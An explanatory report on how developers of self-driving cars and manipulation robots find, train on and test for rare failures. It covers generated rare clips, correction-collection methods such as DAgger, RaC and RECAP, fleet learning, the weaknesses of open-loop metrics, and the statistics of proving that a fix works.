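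The test is also very small. Liu and colleagues describe 53 test events, but the averages and percentages in their results fit only 18 scenes: eight complex intersections, two with cyclists, six with uncommon vehicles and two work zones. With 18 scenes, the model trained on random clips collided in two, and the model trained with generated rare clips collided in none. If each of those two collisions had been equally likely to come from either model, both would have come from the first about a quarter of the time. A model with no collisions in 18 scenes could still have a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

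Adding Waymo's clips, whether real or generated, brought back a collision at one complex intersection. Liu and colleagues think this happened because Waymo's clips match the test poorly. Cones or closures change the usual path in 671 of NVIDIA's examples and 52 of Waymo's, and a person directs traffic in 62 of NVIDIA's and none of Waymo's. The explanation is plausible, but a difference of one scene is too small to confirm it.

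### What a generator may get wrong

OpenLongTail started from a real video of each rare event. A developer without such a video has to rely on what the generator learned from other data, and it learns little about rare behaviour from recordings of ordinary driving. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, noted that the available data often contain only typical behaviour. A generator trained on such data might show a motorcyclist falling the way a pedestrian sits down, or a skidding car gripping the road as if it were dry. It also won't produce a situation that nobody thinks to ask for.

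Waymo replies that its world model has learned from far more than driving. A spokeswoman told TTNews that older simulators are limited by the data collected on the road, while the new one can explore situations the fleet has never observed. This is a good answer for how rare events look, since the internet has many videos of floods and fallen motorcyclists, but a weaker one for physics and sensor readings. A video of a flood does not record how lidar pulses reflect off the water or how deep the water has to be before a car floats.

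Searching a simulator can find crashes that an engineer might never have thought to write. In one crash that Feng and colleagues generated, one car cut in from the right, another changed lanes from behind on the left, and a third accelerated, boxing in the car under test. However, the search could only combine lane changes and accelerations, so it could not have produced a fallen rider.

Being able to simulate a rare case does not make a car safe in it. Waymo had simulated a flooded neighbourhood by February 2026, but in May it recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid flooded roads. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) cites this recall and a later one over work zones as evidence that simulation cannot cover every rare case. The column adds that the recalls do not simply show a defect in world models. Waymo may not have trained on generated floods, or may have trained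 on the wrong kind.

### How well simulation predicts real driving

The studies above give good evidence that parts of a simulator can be accurate. Dash2Sim's reconstructed positions are accurate to within centimetres, apart from the possible shift on the map. Importance sampling gives the same crash rate as normal simulated traffic, with a similar mix of crash types and severities. But Feng and colleagues assume that their normal traffic represents real traffic, and OpenLongTail tested its models only in simulation. Neither compared a simulated crash rate with one from public roads.

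If the assumed traffic is wrong, the estimated crash rate will be wrong too. In the cut-in example, if dangerous cut-ins happen on three trips in 100,000 rather than the assumed one, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. Simulating more trips would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can make a car seem safer or more dangerous than it is. The risk is higher with hand-built simulators, which Ghosh and colleagues consider less realistic in both appearance and behaviour than scenes taken from real video.

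Training can tolerate more error in generated data than measurement can. Generated riders don't have to appear at the right frequency or look perfect, as long as the model gets better at handling real ones. A developer can check this by keeping some real fallen riders out of training, but it will have few to test on, because that shortage is why it generated data. If the model detects all ten riders in the test, it could still be missing up to a quarter of the fallen riders it meets on the road.

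## Learning from rare failures in robot manipulation

Robot manipulation means grasping and moving objects, as in folding laundry or packing orders. Its corner cases include a twisted sleeve or two cardboard sheets that stick together. Developers can follow the same steps as carmakers, but they have far fewer machines to collect data from. The largest fleet in the studies below has 96 robots, while more than 8 million vehicles upload data to Mobileye. Developers also have to deal with more variety, because a home robot may have to handle thousands of objects that slip, bend or break in different ways.

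Most robot manipulation failures do little damage and are easy to repeat. If a robot drops a shirt, someone can put it back and let the robot try again, so engineers can repeat the same failure hundreds of times. They cannot do that with a rider lying in front of a moving car. This advantage shrinks outside the laboratory, where a robot might drop and break a customer's wine glass. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that failures in real use are costly, hard to diagnose and often irreversible.

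A robot's own small errors also take it into positions that no demonstration covers, as probably happened to the cars in NVIDIA's simulation. This matters more in manipulation, where a task can last thousands of steps and one tilted object affects every later step.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has learned from demonstrations to put a phone in a box, which takes $T$ steps. As long as everything looks as it did in the demonstrations, the model chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. After one wrong action the phone lies at an angle the model has never seen, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then produces $T-t+1$ wrong actions. Adding up over all the steps gives an expected total of at most

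$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=200$, that is about 20 wrong actions per attempt. A robot that recovered immediately from each mistake would average $\varepsilon T=0.2$. Doubling the task length quadruples the first number and doubles the second.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the limit as $T^2\varepsilon$ and note that growth this fast occurs in some problems. Most robots do better than the worst case because they recover from some of their mistakes by luck. But more demonstrations of the same kind only reduce $\varepsilon$ and do not teach the robot what to do after an error, because a skilled demonstrator rarely makes one.

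### Collecting corrections where the robot goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples:

1. Train a model on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model attempt the task.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each state that the model reached.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
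5. Repeat, and keep the version that performs best on a validation test.

If $J$ is the total cost of an attempt, the method can find a model with

$$J(\text{model})\le J(\text{expert})+uT\varepsilon$$

plus a small constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the robot itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert can straighten a tilted phone in three steps, $u$ is about 3 and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the phone has fallen and cracked, not even an expert can save the attempt. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the limit is back to $T^2\varepsilon$. DAgger therefore helps with mistakes that someone can still undo.

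Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games and on handwriting recognition. The third step is awkward on a physical robot, because people find it hard to say how they would have moved two arms without moving them. A variant called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets a person watch the robot and take control when it gets into trouble. The person's actions during the takeover then become training data, much as they do in a supervised car.

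### Teaching a robot to back up and retry

An operator who takes over from a stuck robot usually continues the task from that point. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) told operators to back up first. In one task, a two-armed robot slides a hanger into a T-shirt's collar and hangs the shirt on a rack. If the robot misses the collar, the operator moves the arms back to a position the demonstrations cover, then completes that part of the task. The attempt ends there, because later steps would start from a situation the operator had helped to create.

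Backing up should be easier to learn than inserting the hanger, since many positions are good enough to restart from. And if each attempt works with probability $q$, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is

$$(1-q)^k$$

With $q=0.6$, one attempt fails 40% of the time, but three in a row all fail only 6.4% of the time. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so retrying helps much less when a failure is reproducible rather than random. For example, a model that misjudges the collar on every shirt made of a certain fabric will miss on every retry.

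Hu and colleagues compared their result with those of two earlier systems, ALOHA Unleashed and Seed GR-3, on similar shirt-hanging tasks.

| System | Training data for the task | Shirts hung successfully |
|---|---|---|
| ALOHA Unleashed | About 89 hours, 5,345 demonstrations | 75.0% |
| Seed GR-3 | 116 hours, plus images and text | About 63.6% |
| RaC | 5 hours | 78.3% |

RaC's success rate comes from 60 trials, too few to show that it beats 75%, but reaching a similar rate with so little data is impressive. Some of the saving in data may come from differences in the robots and the set-up. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC was at least twice as efficient as collecting additional complete demonstrations, and that it outperformed HG-DAgger. They didn't count attempts that the robot completed alone towards the collection budget, although a person had to watch those too.

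In later rounds of training, the robot both backed up and succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. However, the later models had also trained on more data, which could explain both changes. An experiment in simulation gives firmer support for one of the rules, ending an attempt after a takeover. With the same amount of data, models improved faster when attempts ended after a takeover than when they continued.

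### Learning from the robot's own attempts

According to Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general models for robots, demonstrations alone can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but getting one that succeeds every time is very hard. Takeovers help, but they interrupt the robot, vary in quality and do little to make it faster. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, the company's method for also training on what the robot does by itself, including its failures.

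After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. A second model, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step has a reward $r$ of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. If $V(o_t)$ is minus the predicted number of remaining steps in situation $o_t$, the advantage of the next $N$ steps is

$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

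Suppose the value function predicts 60 more steps to fold a shirt. The robot takes ten steps, and the prediction falls by 20, to 40. The advantage is $-10-40+60=10$ because the robot made ten more steps of progress than it took. If the robot instead lets go of a sleeve during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 75, the advantage is −25.

The main model then trains on all the data, with a text label that marks each action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. Human corrections are always labeled positive. When the robot is operating, the software always supplies the positive label, so the model can learn from failed attempts without imitating them.

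Adding data from the robot's own attempts and from corrections roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour on espresso making and on folding varied laundry. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Box assembly took longer to improve. Each of its two training rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human help. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. Most of the remaining box failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

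One experiment targeted an earlier version of the model that often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers laid the shirt out in the way that caused this failure and let the robot practise. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that practice can remove a known failure. But the failure was common from that starting position, and because the experiment used one orange shirt, it does not show whether the correction works on other shirts.

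The researchers would first have to learn what causes a rare failure. If a mistake happens once in 1,000 folds, 1,200 ordinary attempts would produce only about one example. Once they know the cause, they can recreate it on a table as often as they like.

Nobody can run 1,200 attempts for every rare failure, so a more general model would be valuable. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a successor that the company says matches models specialised for single tasks. The company also says the model can combine skills from different tasks, for example to fold laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry data. These claims are about new tasks and don't show how often the model fails on familiar ones.

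### Pooling experience across a fleet

A failure that one robot rarely meets will come up more often across a fleet. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 16 robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. The robots restocked shelves, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. They started with a model trained on demonstrations, earlier attempts and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The robots then worked for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new data, while a central computer kept updating the model and sending it back to them.

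| Method | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| New method, before the robots' four hours of work | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| New method, after them | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The gain from four hours of work is large, particularly on tasks that take three to five minutes. On these long tasks, though, the score is an average over the steps, with half credit for a step that needed a second try. A robot that failed one step out of eight every time would score 0.875 without ever completing a task. Wang and colleagues also built their own version of RECAP for several tasks at once, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Physical Intelligence's version would have done.

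*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 AgiBot robots. After an initial stage of demonstrations and takeovers, people stopped correcting the robots but still reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. The search, similar to those used on driving logs, compared camera images and joint positions and typically kept the ten closest matches. Training then used those successful moments more often, and the model never copied the failed actions.

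The researchers tested each model 120 times per task on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 1.67% | 0.83% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 14.17% | 1.67% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 40.00% | 2.50% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 18.33% | 6.67% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 20.83% | 1.67% |
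| Average | | 19.00% | 2.67% |

The final models also succeeded more often than people who operated the same robots remotely, by 16.7 percentage points on average. Those people would probably have done much better with their own hands.

More robots generally helped. On phone packing, success rose from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96. With only eight, training made the model worse than its starting point on both phone packing and stool assembly. The researchers suspect that small fleets had too few varied successes to match the failures. This is a serious limit for rare cases, because the search can't find a useful example if no robot has ever recovered from a certain position. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the study cannot separate the effect of more robots from that of more data.

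The results are still averages, and two failures in 120 trials are consistent with a true failure rate from about 0.5% to 6%. A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts had only an 11% chance of appearing in those trials.

### Robots that work whole shifts

Rare failures are more likely to appear in long runs, but most robot tests last seconds or minutes, according to *Physical AI* (2026). The survey lists exceptions, including the STRANDS project, whose mobile robots ran for a combined 104 days in four deployments, and Physical Intelligence's robot, which made espresso for 13 hours. It recommends that researchers report failures, maintenance and human help as well as running time.

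Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two customers that use its models in paid work. Weave's robots fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat. Adding Weave's own data to the model's general training reduced missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by half. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92% autonomy for the laundry robot and 165 items an hour for the packing robot.

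If 96.4% refers to working time, people controlled the packing robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could mean a hundred ten-second corrections or one long intervention. Ultra says the model now recovers more intelligently in edge cases, but doesn't say how many there were. Its remote staff correct the robot's mistakes, and the corrections become new training data, as in HG-DAgger. These are companies' accounts of their own products, although live customer orders are a harder test than laboratory trials.

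*Habilis-β* (2026) proposes a more informative measure. A robot repeats its task, typically for an hour, and testers count how often it exceeds a time limit or someone has to stop it. This can detect errors that build up from one cycle to the next, which separate short trials miss. An hour is still far too short to reliably catch a failure that occurs once in 1,000 hours. A warehouse robot working eight hours a day would have such a failure about every 125 days, while a fleet of 100 would have one every day or two. Ultra says it is moving towards hundreds of deployments, so it could soon publish how often each kind of failure recurs.

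Home robots are further behind. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found that household tasks are still mostly demonstrations. Dobb-E, one of the best-documented home studies, collected 13 hours of data in 22 homes and reached 81% success over 109 tasks with a simple gripper. By comparison, food-service operators typically want more than 95% reliability before they commit to a robot.

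### The dispute over the data gap

Robot developers disagree about how to get enough data. Van der Hoeven explains in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap* that a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read the text that large language models train on. No comparable collection exists for robots. Goldberg (2025) argues in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that conventional engineering can close this gap. Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and is also affiliated with Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots.

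Goldberg proposes building robots that are useful now, using hand-designed methods where learning falls short, and collecting data from them while they earn money. A fleet of 96 robots working around the clock would need more than 1,000 years to record 100,000 years of data, while 10,000 robots would need ten. Customers will pay for 10,000 robots only if the robots already work. The Robot Report describes a heated debate between roboticists who favour this approach and those who would rather collect more data to train humanoid robots.

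The strongest counterexample comes from Generalist, a company that trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of manipulation recorded in homes, warehouses and workplaces. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* states that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The company found that the model's error in predicting the next action fell predictably as the training set grew. But 270,000 hours is only about 31 years, and an hour of manipulation is hard to compare with an hour of reading, so neither figure shows how much data a robot needs.

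Like the open-loop driving tests, the prediction error barely registers rare failures and does not show what happens after the robot's own mistakes.

Public datasets are smaller. AgiBot has released more than a million episodes, or about 3,000 hours, and several universities built a shared dataset called DROID. These datasets help laboratories without a fleet train models to grasp ordinary objects, but they contain few examples of robots recovering when something goes wrong. Hu and colleagues checked 1% of DROID and found a recovery in only 3.68% of those episodes and a correction in 16.58%. A recovery recorded on one robot may also be hard for a robot with different arms and cameras to copy.

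In 2026, Generalist followed up with GEN-1, trained on half a million hours of data. Much of the data comes from devices that people wear while they work, according to RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026). Such data are cheap to collect and include the small adjustments people make with their hands, but they cannot include the positions that a particular robot's own errors lead to. Robots still have to supply those. Generalist says it needed only one hour of robot data for each of its results.

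The customer deployments support part of Goldberg's argument, since Ultra's robots do paid work and collect data from their mistakes. But the robots run on large learned models, which suggests that a developer doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. The AgiBot studies also show that a modest amount of a robot's own experience can improve a broadly trained model.

None of this work measures how failure rates on rare cases change with more data. According to The Robot Report, Generalist claims an average success rate of 99% for GEN-1 on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, and acknowledges that some tasks need more than 99%. At 165 items an hour, a 1% failure rate would mean a failure about every 36 minutes. The average does not show whether those failures are unrelated or whether the robot fails every time on the same kind of bag.

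## Testing whether a rare failure is fixed

After retraining a model on fallen riders, engineers usually rerun the drive that went wrong. If the car now stops, they know the model handles that one case, but not whether it would stop for fallen riders it has never encountered. They also don't know whether the whole system is as safe as before, because retraining can make a model worse at other tasks or make it brake for shadows.

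In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a correction that worked only on the errors it was designed for. They had noticed that leading end-to-end models often fail ordinary turns at junctions in simulation, most often by leaving the road or hitting something beside it. They took a model that could already make most turns in one simulator and trained it further on drives in which they pushed the car off its path and labelled the way back. The retrained model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, while a control model trained equally long without the new drives recovered from 14. Without a push, however, the retrained model passed no more turns than the control on any of three test sets. Two other versions beat the models they started from by 8 and 9 percentage points on one test set, but the longer training explained most of that gain, so comparing them only with their starting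 models would have overstated the effect of the new data.

### From replay to public roads

Developers can run the cheap and harmless tests first, so that most faulty corrections fail before they can hurt anyone.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the failed drive | What the new model would do at that moment | Whatever would follow from a different action |
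| Unseen variations | Whether the correction works for other riders, roads and light | Variations that nobody collected or generated |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the car gets past the rider safely | Errors in the simulated images, physics and traffic |
| Test track | How the real sensors, brakes and tyres perform | Real traffic, and riders who look unlike the dummy |
| Supervised public road | New problems in ordinary traffic | The rare case itself, and what would have happened without a takeover |
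| Limited release | How the system copes with nobody at the wheel | Failures too rare for a few cars to meet |

A model can pass a single simulated test by luck. In one simulator, Gao and colleagues ran each model through every turn from eight starts with slightly different positions, directions and speeds. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns. Rotating the car by 4° as it entered the junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Engineers should therefore rerun the fallen-rider scenario from many starts and count the passes.

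Test results also depend on the simulator. One model passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another. On average, models passed 64% in the simulator their developers used for training or reporting results, and 36% in the other two. A team that has tuned its model in one simulator would learn more from testing it in a different one.

On a test track, engineers can lay a soft dummy in the lane and change its clothing, angle and distance between runs. These runs produce real lidar returns and braking distances, but a model could learn to recognise the dummy rather than people.

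Supervised driving on public roads hardly tests the correction. At the hypothetical rate of one fallen rider per 100 million miles, a hundred test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would pass one about every 27 years. But they would pass many bags, tarpaulins and shadows every day, so the developer can quickly find out whether the car now brakes unnecessarily. In a limited release, the developer can put the new software on half the cars in one area and leave the old version on the rest. Both groups then drive in the same weather and traffic, which makes their records easier to compare.

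### Keeping test clips apart from training clips

Engineers have to keep whole drives out of training, not just single frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. That isn't enough on its own, because two cars from the same fleet may have filmed the same rider from different lanes. Cars also pass the same streets every day, and a model could learn that a low shape outside a particular pharmacy is a person. Engineers should therefore put all recordings from one place, including edited or generated versions, in either the training set or the test set, never both. Waymo's public collection of rare scenes, WOD-E2E, goes further by including some cities only in the test set.

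Simulated tests have the same weakness if a model has trained on the test scenarios. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures this effect with 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair share a location and traffic, but one contains a standard scenario and the other a variation the models had not trained on, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. Across seven models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the variations. One model's success rate fell from 85% to 58% even though it received the true position of every object, so poor perception cannot be the whole explanation.

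The most extreme variation put a wall across the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four best models dropped from near-perfect scores on the standard version to zero on this one. One of them had lidar, which measures the distance to the wall regardless of the picture. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95% of the variations, so nearly all of them were solvable.

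Each time engineers study a failed test clip and adjust the model, that clip becomes less useful as evidence about unseen cases. Waymo hides the answers to its public test and, according to Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, allows each entrant six submissions every 30 days. A developer can similarly hold back a final set of clips that the engineers working on the fix never see.

### Why distance from one recorded path misleads

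The usual open-loop score is the average distance between the model's planned path and the path the car took. It takes little compute and works acceptably when there is only one sensible thing to do.

A model that hits someone can score better on average distance from the recorded driver's position than one that plans a safe way around them. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour towards a rider lying 30 metres ahead, and the recorded driver brakes evenly and stops two metres short. One model plans to keep its speed and steer safely around the rider, so after five seconds it is about 39 metres further down the road than the recorded driver. Another model copies the driver's braking exactly but starts a quarter of a second late. It scores far better because it never gets more than 3.4 metres ahead of the recorded car, yet it hits the rider at between 6 and 7 miles an hour.

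### How the Rater Feedback Score works

Xu and colleagues at Waymo introduced the Rater Feedback Score for such cases. For each test scene, software proposes up to 64 paths and narrows them to about a dozen. Trained raters choose three that represent different responses, including at least one good one. Each chosen path starts with ten points. Raters deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several faults combine. The researchers treat a score of 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

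The score then depends on how close the model's plan comes to a rated path after three seconds and after five. At speeds of 11 metres a second (about 25 miles an hour) or more, the plan may differ by these amounts without losing points:

| Time | Sideways | Along the road |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 metre | 4.0 metres |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 metres | 7.2 metres |

The limits shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values. If $s$ is the raters' score for a path, $\Delta$ the plan's distance from it and $\tau$ the limit in each direction, the plan receives

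$$s\times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)},\qquad m=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{side}}}{\tau_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

If the raters gave 8 to a path around the fallen rider, a plan 1.5 metres to one side of it after three seconds gets $8\times0.1^{0.5}\approx2.5$ for that moment. If the plan is within the limits after five seconds, it gets 8 for that moment, and the two scores average about 5.3. Xu and colleagues raise any such average below 4 to 4. The overall score is the average of the scores for 11 scenario types, so each type counts equally however many scenes it has.

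The model that steers around the rider now gets credit, as long as the raters included a similar path. But the late-braking model would get full marks for a plan that hits the rider, because it is 2.3 metres too far along the road after three seconds and 3.4 metres after five, both within the limits. Waymo chose generous limits along the road because depth is hard to estimate from camera images. The minimum score causes another problem, since a safe swerve that no rater considered and a path straight over the rider can both score 4.

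The choice of test moment may also make the task easier. Raters pick a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, and the model receives the car's speed and path over the preceding four seconds. A model could continue the braking in that history without detecting the rider. On an older dataset, nuScenes, a simple network matched the best open-loop results using only the car's speed and acceleration. Developers could check whether a model relies on the car's recent motion by blanking out the camera images and measuring how far the score falls.

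### Current results

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) has the best published score on WOD-E2E's hidden test. It adds a small controller to an unchanged copy of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 to adjust how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its path. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored nearly as well with a much simpler model that has no language component and examines the parts of the image along each candidate path. The table also includes *DriveMA* (2026), a vision-language-action model, and *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), the top entry in Waymo's 2025 competition.

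| Model | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rowe and colleagues | June 2025 | 7.99 |
| *DriveMA*, larger version | May 2026 | 8.08 |
| Seo and Joa | October 2026 | 8.14 |
| Sun and colleagues | November 2026 | 8.11 |

The leaders now score about as well on this measure as the drives Waymo recorded. Rowe and colleagues calculated a score of 8.13 for the recorded paths, although they used the validation scenes rather than the hidden test scenes. The top scores are also very close. If scores vary by about two points from scene to scene, the choice of 1,505 test scenes alone could easily shift an average by 0.05, twice the gap between the top two.

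A model could average 8.11 and still score the minimum of 4 on one scene in ten, if it scored 8.57 on the rest. Results by scenario type are more informative. Among the ten methods that Sun and colleagues compare, the highest score for construction was 8.95, but none scored above 7.9 for cyclists, the type that includes riders losing control nearby. The smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 8.06 overall but 7.25 on the "spotlight" scenes, which Waymo selected because they were especially difficult.

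### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Waymo tested its Rater Feedback Score by moving a simulated car along the rated paths while the surrounding traffic reacted. Xu and colleagues report that the path with the best score was also the best on the simulation's measures, such as collisions and progress, in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for average distance. They call the score a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety. However, the car followed fixed paths, so no model was driving and errors couldn't build up. The experiment supports the raters' judgement of paths, but it doesn't show that a model with a higher score drives better.

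In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for models evaluated with both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

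| Open-loop score | Models | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM, overall | 8 | 0.90 |
| NAVSIM, progress only | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM, collisions only | 8 | 0.45 |

Lower distance scores are better, so a correlation of −0.36 is in the right direction, but it is weak and, with only seven models, could well be chance. NAVSIM checks each four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, using the same formula that Liu and colleagues used to rank paths for reinforcement learning. Its scores predicted closed-loop results much better, but still ranked some models wrongly. The most cautious model came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed-loop driving, partly because Bench2Drive penalises driving too slowly. Eight models are too few to rely on the exact figure, and the study did not include the Rater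 Feedback Score.

A strong correlation between rankings also doesn't show how well the models drive. Gao and colleagues analyzed the turns in NAVSIM separately and found that four models planned 86% to 95% of them correctly. The same models passed between 9% and 68% in closed-loop simulation, depending on the model and the simulator, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed at least 88%. NAVSIM tests a model only in positions close to those a human driver reached, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own small steering errors.

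Open-loop scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one model. Baniodeh and colleagues found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together as they enlarged a single design, and concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. But correcting a rare failure is a different kind of change from enlarging a model, and can improve the plan in one frame without improving the drive. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends supporting any claim with at least one test on real recordings and one in which the traffic reacts to the car.

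### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose the corrected car meets $n$ fallen riders and handles them all. If its true failure rate is $p$ per encounter, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 100 encounters can be 95% confident that the car fails in less than about 3% of them over the long run. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

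| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters | Miles, at one encounter per 1,000 miles | Miles, at one per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 30,000 | 3 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 300,000 | 30 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 million | 300 billion |

For a situation that occurs every 1,000 miles, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis driving 100 miles a day could collect the 3 million miles in a month. The last column uses the made-up rate for fallen riders. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which drives about 380,000 miles a day, would need more than 20 years to rule out even one failure in ten, and over 2,000 years to rule out one in 1,000. For a case this rare, nearly all the evidence has to come from earlier stages, because road driving can only reveal a correction that fails badly.

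The encounters also have to be independent. Three thousand simulated variations of one recorded rider share the same body, road and camera, so they give the developer a lot of evidence about that rider but much less about other riders. If the car fails once during the test, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 encounters instead of 3,000.

### Comparing failures before and after

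Developers often have a count of failures before and after a fix. Suppose a fleet had five failures in the months before it and one in the months after, with the same number of encounters in each period. That looks like an 80% improvement. But if the fix did nothing, each of the six failures was equally likely to fall in either period, like six coin tosses. The chance of one or none falling in the later period is

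$$\frac{\binom{6}{0}+\binom{6}{1}}{2^6}=\frac{1+6}{64}=\frac{7}{64}\approx 11\%$$

A useless fix would therefore produce a result at least this good about one time in nine. Out of 20 useless fixes, about two would be expected to look this successful. More exposure after the fix makes such a misleading result much less likely. If the fleet had twice as many encounters after the fix as before it, and still only one failure, the probability would drop to 13/729, or about 2%.

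The calculation assumes that nothing else changed. A fix for failures involving fallen motorcyclists may seem to work if it is released in November, because fewer people ride in winter, so developers should count encounters rather than months or miles. A fix may also seem to work because companies tend to act after a run of failures, which would probably have ended anyway if it was partly chance. Running the old and new software at the same time avoids both problems.

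In simulation, engineers can run the original and modified versions through the same scenes. Seo and Joa's controller passed 262 of 300 scenes, compared with 252 for the original model. The strength of this evidence depends on how many scenes had a different outcome. If ten scenes went from failing to passing and none went the other way, a change with no real effect would produce such a one-sided result about once in 1,000 tests. If 30 scenes improved and 20 got worse, it would do at least that well about 10% of the time. Developers should therefore publish how many scenes improved and how many got worse, not just the totals.

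### Whether the whole system is still safe

Passing every test on fallen riders does not show that a self-driving car is safe overall. The obvious measure is deaths per mile, but deaths are rare, at about 1.09 per 100 million miles in US traffic in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) made this figure well known. Fortune (2016) reported that the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before cars went on sale.

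Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, so the distance no longer seems impossible. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. RAND's figure applies only if the fleet has had none. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. Someone also has to decide whether to count a death when a speeding driver hits a stopped robotaxi. And Waymo drove those miles with many versions of its software, so the total is weaker evidence about the latest version.

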